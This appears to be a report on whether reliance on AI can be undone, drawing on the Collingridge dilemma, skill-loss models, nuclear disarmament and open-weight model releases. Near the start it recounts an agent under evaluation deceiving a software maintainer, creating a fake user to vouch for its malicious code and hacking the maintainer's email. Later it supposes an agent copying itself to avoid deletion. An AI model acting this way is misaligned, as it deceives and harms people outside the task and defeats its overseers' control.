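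Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay suggested that research on AI methods might be stuck on established ideas, and predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. The many mathematical results AI produced in 2026 contradict the suggestion and are strong evidence against the prediction. The essay also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Its claim about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so an AI that was better only at changing opinions or raising money for charity would not disprove it.

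They also expected badly behaved systems to fail in tests before they could do serious harm. In Toronto, Christiano described an incident that only partly fits this expectation. According to Field, the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude when the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent hid what it had done from the person who maintained the software, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. The test exposed the behaviour, but only after the agent had deceived and hacked someone outside the test.

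Narayanan has since made the framework's main condition explicit. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture he gave in July, defends the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through AI that improves itself. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study that possibility, among others. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), still treats human and organisational change as the main limit on how fast AI transforms society. It also calls resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks, more than a year and a half after Narayanan and Kapoor first urged governments to invest in it.

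## The view that AI will become irreversible through dependence

AI could also become permanent without a disaster, because people came to rely on it. They could still switch it off in principle, but doing so would become harder each year. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 designers could have altered cars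 easily, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later, when everyone could see these problems, cars had become very difficult to change.

### How entrenchment works

Collingridge's main explanation was interdependence. Other technologies come to depend on a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. A new kind of engine may need new fuel, new filling stations and retrained mechanics. If the old engine displaced an earlier way of travelling, the people who knew that way may have retired.

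*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises one of Collingridge's own cases, electricity supply. Planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built large central power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast came true and seemed to justify another generous one. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". While it lasted, building more large power stations looked safer than saving energy or generating it locally.

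The money already invested in such a system and the people who depend on it both discourage change. Companies compete to improve the established design instead of exploring others. Large organisations and governments commission much of the expert advice, and Collingridge thought this made the experts too optimistic and too focused on technical questions.

He looked for four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. AI fits this pattern only partly. A data centre is expensive and specialised, but a firm that rents a model over the internet has invested little money in it. The firm is more likely to become dependent because it no longer employs staff who can do the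 work.

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that stay correctable, so that people can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little expense. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several competing options available. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive, partly because it gives up economies of scale.

Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility to build in. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car. He therefore recommends that some of the options under development be correctable, but does not demand this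 of every technology.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the picture of a regulator trying to steer a technology from outside. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so researchers and others can argue about that purpose before there is a product to regulate.

### Entrenched technologies that people changed

The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review) concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. Rich countries cleaned up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Estimated American deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as regulators tightened controls. Manufacturers replaced the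 chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and refiners took the lead out of petrol.

Railways are an older example. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the move to a single standard.

In all these cases people kept the service, whether driving, refrigeration or train travel, and changed the part that caused trouble. The cases are good evidence that societies can repair an entrenched technology, but much weaker evidence that they can give one up. These precedents would be encouraging if the harm from AI came from a replaceable component, such as a badly trained model, but less so if it came from reliance on AI.

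The UCLA article also explains why some risks were easier to control. Regulators did well when a harm came from a measurable flow of a substance whose effects scientists already understood. Collingridge had considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but regulators did well there too, because a few competent organisations ran the plants and almost everyone agreed that strict safety was necessary. They struggled when harm depended on how millions of people chose to use a general-purpose tool, or when the technology was hard to define. The article places AI in this last group. It also warns that regulation can safely lag only if the damaged system does not collapse in the meantime.

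### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this argument to whole societies. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. AI could remove that need and, by doing so, weaken people's ability to steer them.

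In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would lose much of their influence as customers. Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. A government with automated security forces and tax revenue from AI companies would have less reason to fear its voters or its army.

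Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it may fear falling behind its rivals. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. People then get worse at the work before AI has fully replaced them, which makes AI more attractive.

Some remedies could deepen the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect trouble in one part of society to spread to the others, ending in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. At first, the loss would be permanent only because societies were unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to reverse it. It would become impossible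 to reverse if people lost the power to make that decision.

Kulveit and colleagues support each step with plausible incentives, and the oil states are a useful precedent for one step, but they have no example of the whole process. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited rising American employment and wages, which suggest that the process had not gone far in the labour market. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version in which people grow richer while their share of economic power falls, and prosperity alone would not reveal that decline. They propose tracking the decline directly, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

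*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route, in which damage accumulates until a society can no longer absorb a shock. In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. People could manage any one of these problems, but together they wear down resilience until a modest further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that keeps running without needing people, whereas Kasirzadeh's crosses a threshold and breaks down. She does not estimate how likely her scenario is.

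Jedlička criticises both accounts for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, and China's government can restrict AI more tightly than America's. A permanent loss of influence everywhere is therefore less likely than it would seem if all countries were treated alike.

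This criticism is fair, but the loom-breakers are a poor example of successful resistance, since Jedlička concedes their direct impact was short-lived. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc in its defence, which would entrench AI further. Strikes and revolts have worked because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance has a good chance of succeeding while that is still true and a much poorer chance afterwards.

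### Losing the skills needed to go back

A society that wanted to give up AI would need people who could do the work without it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of how that ability might disappear. It assumes that people learn only by practising, that they learn faster if they already have some skill, and that they forget what they do not use. If $H$ is human skill and $D$ is the share of work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1, then

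$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD.$$

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting. The small number $\varepsilon$, usually 0.01, stands for what people could relearn from scratch through education. A second equation governs delegation:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}.$$

Here $K$ is the AI's ability and $\bar{D}$ is the average level of delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. Together, the two equations describe a feedback loop in which delegation erodes skill and a less skilled person has more reason to delegate.

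In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to about 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, in which a better tool leaves its users much less capable. At $K = 0.90$, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised average skill to about 0.31, and requiring two-fifths raised it to 0.53.

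The evidence that skills fade is stronger than the evidence for a sudden collapse. Park and colleagues took one published result from each of four fields and set the forgetting rate $\beta$ to match each result. In the model, a person who delegates everything loses half of a skill after a time of $\ln 2/\beta$, which gives the half-lives below.

| Group | Result | Implied half-life of the skill | Main difficulty |
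|---|---|---|---|
| Students with unrestricted GPT-4 | Scored 17% below a control group in an exam without AI, after four sessions | 15 sessions | They may never have learned the material, which differs from losing a skill |
| 19 experienced endoscopists | Rate of detecting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell by 21% after 12 weeks with AI | 8 months | Small group |
| GPS users | Heavier use went with a greater decline in spatial memory over three years | 6 years | A correlation, from which the modellers inferred a 30% loss |
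| Airline pilots | 38% failed basic tests of awareness after long use of autopilot | 29 years | The share of pilots who failed is not the share of skill lost |

With only one result per field, almost any curve of decline would fit. Park and colleagues also matched the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but they accept that this cannot show why scores fell. They describe the threshold near 0.85 as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

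Park and colleagues also predict that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain its skills. But at the fitted rates, ten years of complete reliance would leave pilots with 79% of their skills, though endoscopists would keep almost none.

Even from zero, recovery speeds up as skill returns. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and no AI, the first equation gives about $4.6/\alpha$ to get halfway back, compared with $50/\alpha$ if learning stayed as slow as it was at the start. When Park and colleagues tested different values of $\varepsilon$, recovery took 28 to 78 time units. The longest recovery would take about 18 months if a unit is a week, or 78 years if it is a year.

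The more useful lesson is about $\varepsilon$. Children start with no mathematics and learn a lot of it within ten years because they have teachers and textbooks. A profession could probably recover a lost skill in a similar way if some of its members had kept practising, but recovery would be much harder if the last people able to teach the skill had retired.

### The value of waiting

If dependence is hard to reverse, that may be a reason to adopt AI more slowly. Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s for choices such as whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

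Suppose that building something now brings an immediate benefit of 2. Later it will bring either a further benefit of 20 or a loss of 22, with equal odds, and everyone will learn which before it happens.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, with free reversal later | 2 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 12 |
| Build now, with no reversal | 2 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 22 | 1 |
| Wait, then build only if the news is good | 0 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 10 |

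People should build now if they can undo the choice, and wait if they can't. An analyst who only averaged the later payments would miss this difference, because building irreversibly has an expected value of 1 and so looks worthwhile.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If $B$ is the uncertain later payoff from building, and not building pays nothing, the value of being able to wait and learn is

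$$E[\max(0,B)] - \max(0,E[B]),$$

where $E$ means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example this is 10 − 0 = 10. Economists call it quasi-option value, and it is never negative.

The same calculation also gives the value of correctability. Suppose reversal reduces the payoff by $c$. People reverse only when the news is bad, so building now is worth $12 - c/2$, which is better than waiting as long as $c$ is below 4. Collingridge's advice amounts to keeping $c$ small. Croy objects that early on nobody knows the payoffs or the odds needed for the calculation.

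Irreversibility does not always favour waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. In the example, building now would be the better choice, even though it is irreversible, if its immediate benefit were more than 11 instead of 2.

Sunstein objects that delay can also cause permanent losses. If AI would have helped to cure a disease, the deaths of patients during the delay are permanent. In the example, waiting is the worse choice if it causes a loss of more than 9. Precautions can also be costly to undo. The OECD points out that money spent on specialised equipment such as fishing fleets may be impossible to recover.

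The other objection is that people may learn nothing by waiting. Without new information, the average later payoff from building is minus 1, so someone who waited would never build and would end up with 0, whereas building at once would be worth 1. Fisher accepts that postponement has value only because people learn in the meantime.

Sometimes people can learn only by building. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed holds oil, and they agree that this strengthens the case for some development. But it need not justify full development. Suppose that irreversibly building a tenth of the project reveals whether the whole would succeed. The expected value of building that tenth first is 0.2 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 2.2, or 9.1, which is nearly as good as waiting for free information.

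The value of waiting before relying on AI depends largely on whether small trials reveal the harms of large-scale dependence. A hospital can test whether its doctors lose skill and can require them to practise, but no trial of that size would show how a government behaves once it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Waiting is also less useful to a company or country that expects its rivals to go ahead, because it may lose the opportunity before it has learned enough to decide.

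## Can a weapon be uninvented? The case of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of an invention that nobody can take back. A group of prominent American defence scholars compared their discovery to that of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". On this view, disarmament can only be temporary, because any government could consult the textbooks and build the weapons again.

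The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot put fully into words. According to a later version of the article, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, explicit knowledge that is widely stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge can die with the people who hold it. If all design work stopped for perhaps two generations, a government that wanted nuclear weapons would have to partly reinvent them, even if it had the old documents.

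### What the designers remembered

The wartime physicists expected the bomb to be easy to build once factories had produced the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had turned out to be in engineering.

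MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A newcomer with the right scientific training needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and gave up. The United States had only about fifty good designers at the time, and its factories depended on workers who knew how to fill the gaps in written specifications.

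Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to describe their work as a craft that people can learn only by testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs. A more serious problem with this evidence is that nearly all the people interviewed had worked on highly refined weapons, and a cruder, heavier weapon might need much less judgement.

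### How quickly other countries followed

If documents were enough, countries that started later should have finished sooner. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the opposite.

| Country | Work began | First test or usable weapon | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | There were none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
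| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but not the prototype it was promised |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

Britain had the best start. Its scientists compiled a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating all the work. They first planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the atomic programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The bomb they finished differed from the American one.

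These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, and production usually took far more money and people. The Americans also had a wartime urgency and a budget that few others could match. France may have been slower than the United States for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge.

American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still took several years to master the design. If those reports are right, Pakistan needed more than a design and uranium to build a bomb.

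The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, could also draw on existing material, and its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures show little about how hard it is to copy an existing design. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme up to the mid-1990s succeeded at its first test, which they accept counts against their argument. The history of the hydrogen bomb also counts against it, because three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

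### Why a second invention would be easier

In 1942 nobody knew for certain that an atomic bomb would work, but everyone has known since Hiroshima. A government that knows a project can succeed will keep paying for it through early failures. The Soviet research effort was modest until 1945, when Stalin gave the bomb top priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi count this knowledge that the bomb works as one of the main limits on uninvention, since it is hard to imagine people ceasing to believe that nuclear weapons are possible.

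The US government tested how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon with public sources and the knowledge that one could work. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore began in 1964 to find out how many countries might eventually acquire the bomb. The laboratory hired three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them access only to unclassified sources. They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer later told them it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. One of the three said their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work".

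The result is strong evidence that secrecy about the design offers little protection. It has two gaps as evidence that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. Nobody built the bomb, and much of the trouble at Los Alamos had come in turning ideas into objects. The physicists also had help from experienced bomb designers, who calculated the results of tests that the physicists described in writing. A country starting again after two generations without nuclear weapons would have no such designers to ask.

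A state trying to build nuclear weapons could find some of the skills outside weapons programmes. Nuclear power stations train people to handle fissile material, and manufacturers now sell equipment that the first programmes had to make for themselves. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes sent their own students to laboratories abroad, often to work on peaceful nuclear energy, and then brought them home. They almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. Engineers can also work out missing know-how if they persist. Iranian engineers had all the parts for their centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves until the engineers traced the fault to a small mistake in assembly. Carrigan thinks this probably delayed them by a few weeks.

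Iraq bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies from the 1970s onwards and still had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its best source of plutonium, but Iraq was also short of skilled people. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined country without stopping it, which gives other governments time to act.

### Losing skills by accident

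The United States has since accidentally lost some of its own knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When engineers needed more around 2000 to refurbish ageing warheads, they found that few records survived and that almost everyone who had made it had left. They built a new facility and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was faulty. Eventually they discovered that the original material got its properties from an impurity in one ingredient. Modern purification removed the impurity, and the workers of the 1980s had never known that it mattered.

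The engineers were making Fogbank again by about 2008. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument holds for this material, because documents were not enough and the engineers had to redo part of the work from scratch. But a rich country with working laboratories and old samples for comparison solved the problem in less than a decade. A country that had also lost the rest of its weapons programme would have found it harder.

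The American ability to test nuclear weapons has decayed in a similar way. The last American test was in 1992, and from 1993 presidential policy required the government to be able to carry out another within two to three years. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) cites a 2021 report from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that doubted the government could do so. The test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". This happened even though the government had wanted to keep the option open, paid for exercises, and kept a list of retired staff to call on.

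The warheads themselves have fared better, at great expense. In a 2012 study that Ritchie discusses, Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke describe how the laboratories kept their knowledge credible after testing stopped, through what they see as continual repair. To keep existing warheads essentially as they were, the laboratories rebuilt equipment, reorganised themselves around computer simulation, and persuaded sceptics that simulation could replace tests. This weakens the comparison with fire, which anyone can relight, because an arsenal becomes unreliable if people neglect it.

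### Unmaking a weapons complex

Ritchie builds on this to explain what irreversible disarmament could mean. A nuclear arsenal depends on materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. A government that dismantles its warheads but keeps the rest could rebuild them fairly quickly. Ritchie calls this "weak" decline, borrowing terms from research on how technologies disappear. In "strong" decline, the government also closes the factories, lets the teams disperse and stops treating the weapons as necessary, and each missing element makes the others harder to restore.

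The United States began to lose some of its ability to make nuclear weapons in the 1990s, without any decision to disarm. The Soviet Union had collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers. Safety and environmental problems closed the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which ended production of one type of warhead. Officials estimated that replacing the plant's capabilities would take at least 12 years. Congress became alarmed and commissioned reports on the loss of expertise, and the government spent heavily to reverse the decline.

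That episode shows that a weapons complex can weaken quickly, and that a government that still wants one can rescue it. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee that disarmament is irreversible. A country determined to rearm, however much time and money it took, could probably do so. Disarmament can therefore be permanent only in the weaker sense that rearming would take more time and resources than a government is willing to commit. Ritchie distinguishes a country's capacity to rearm from its intention to do so, and losing the capacity does the most to prevent rearmament when the intention is also weak.

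### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but they had inherited them from the Soviet Union.

The South African government had six finished bombs and was building a seventh when it ended the programme around 1990. It dismantled the bombs, melted down the uranium parts, destroyed the design documents and closed the plant that had enriched the uranium. In July 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

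Because the bombs no longer existed, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to check the government's claim by accounting for the uranium. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade material it could have produced, and compared this with what the government had declared. If the declared amount had been much smaller, the government might have been hiding a bomb. The inspectors also visited the former weapons buildings, interviewed staff, and watched workers disable the shafts dug for underground tests. They found the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have made.

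After giving up its bombs, South Africa kept the enriched uranium, under inspection, along with a research reactor, a nuclear power station and the people who had built the bombs. Those people were well trained. Carrigan reports that five of the country's laboratory heads had studied at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. In Ritchie's terms, the country gave up its intention and its finished weapons but kept much of its capacity. It has not rearmed in more than thirty years, although in the early 1990s it could have done so more easily than almost any other country without the bomb.

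South Africa's arsenal was small and only about a decade old, so it was much less entrenched than the American or Russian one. American intelligence also monitored the programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and secret, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi.

### Fewer weapons, the same knowledge

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. It is now roughly 12,000, including more than 2,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the total. Nautilus counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. There were four when the Nth Country Experiment began.

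Most of the treaties behind much of the reduction are no longer in force. New START, the last agreement restricting American and Russian long-range weapons, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 because the two countries had already used the one extension it allowed. China, which the treaty never covered, is enlarging its arsenal. A fall of more than four-fifths is a large recovery, but governments could reverse part of it.

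That fall happened even as knowledge of how the weapons work spread. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a coffee-table book that discussed their design in detail by the late 1980s. Fissile material did not spread in the same way, because countries had to make it in large, expensive plants that were hard to hide. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, reached 45,000. Smaller plants are now possible, but inspectors can still measure the uranium that enters and leaves them.

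The scarcity of fissile material mainly limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. It does not explain why the two largest arsenals shrank, since the United States and Russia had more material than they needed. They cut their arsenals because the Cold War ended, but the physical nature of the material helped make the cuts last. Under an agreement signed in 1993, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from retired warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Using that uranium in weapons again would require re-enriching it.

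MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought control of fissile material had to come first, with the loss of tacit knowledge slowing rearmament further. Together, the two would give other countries time to notice. They warned that this protection would weaken if a country or a terrorist group could buy the material, because nobody can be sure how much skill a crude weapon would require.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

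Writers on AI policy often look to this history for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and defends the practice even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies ideas about deterrence and shows that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one of the works, the plan failed because the Soviets suspected it would lock in America's lead, and any AI agreement that does the same is likely to meet similar suspicion.

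The comparison is weaker as a guide to whether people could contain AI. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy, so a ban would cost far more. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many proposals would copy the IAEA, but Hatz reports that most analyses of them stress that fast-changing software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

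Several works in the review propose advanced computer chips as the physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan found missing in AI, because only a few companies can make them. One, a 2023 study of arms control by Mauricio Baker, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nuclear history has no close parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build their own, whereas a copied model is ready to run. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls would slow the development of new models more than they would prevent the use of released ones.

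## Can published or leaked information be recalled?

A digital file is much harder to lose than a craft, which can disappear from a country when the people who practise it retire and take their tacit knowledge with them. Every copy of a file is exact and takes almost no effort to make, and one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. To recall a file, someone has to reach every holder, including those who intend to keep it.

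Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a file and 99.9% of them delete it, leaving 100 copies. If everyone who has a copy then makes one for a new person in each of ten rounds, there will be 102,400 copies, more than there were at the start.

The chance of removing every copy of a file falls steeply as the file spreads. If each of $n$ holders independently deletes it with probability $q$, the chance that no copy survives is $q^n$.

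| Holders | Chance that no copy survives if $q$ is 99.9% | Value of $q$ needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.93% |
| 100,000 | practically nil | 99.9993% |

A recall can therefore work in the first hours, while only a handful of people have the file, but it almost never works later. The real odds are worse than the table suggests, because the people who most want to keep a file are the least likely to delete it. An AI agent that had copied itself to avoid deletion would be just as unlikely to delete its copies. Many files do disappear when websites close and drives fail, but mostly because nobody cared about them.

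### The embassy cables and the 1918 influenza genome

In November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Within days Amazon stopped hosting the site, and the company that directed visitors to its address dropped it too. Supporters put copies on more than a thousand other sites.

WikiLeaks then lost control of the cables. It had been releasing them in batches, many with names removed, but an encrypted copy of the whole collection was circulating online. In 2011 two *Guardian* journalists printed the password in a book, believing that it had expired. By September anyone could read all the cables, names included. American officials could do nothing about the copies, but they had already warned hundreds of people named in the cables and moved a few to safer places. That reduced the harm to individuals even though the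 number of copies kept growing.

Scientists chose to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people. American researchers recovered the virus's genes from victims' preserved tissue and published the last of the sequence in October 2005. At the same time, a related team announced that it had rebuilt the virus in a secure laboratory.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* that the genome of the 1918 flu virus should not have been published. They compared it to the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and thought it more dangerous than a bomb design because making a virus doesn't require plutonium. A US government advisory board had reviewed the papers before publication and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. Supporters of publication expected the genome to help scientists explain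 why the virus was so deadly and recognise similar changes in the bird flu then spreading in Asia. They also pointed out that most people had some immunity, because descendants of the 1918 virus had circulated for decades.

No one is known to have used the genome to cause harm in the two decades since, which is some evidence for the board's judgement. Laboratory equipment has become cheaper and more capable, making the published sequence easier to misuse, but defences have improved as well. In 2010 researchers reported that the vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice from the 1918 virus. The board had to decide based on what it knew in 2005, and nobody can reverse that decision now that conditions have changed.

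### From the LLaMA leak to open-weight models

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The largest model had 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but the files kept circulating. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

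Deliberate releases have since mattered far more than leaks, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December by finding when a closed model had first reached the same score as each open one. The strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

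The research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. The gap was six months when an open-weight model had to score higher than a closed model to count as catching up, rather than just come within the margin of error. Both figures may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

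Hacking ability has spread at a similar pace. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026 it was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February and about as capable overall as one from the previous December. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its successor, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by six to seven months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities reach everyone.

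### What a developer can still do after release

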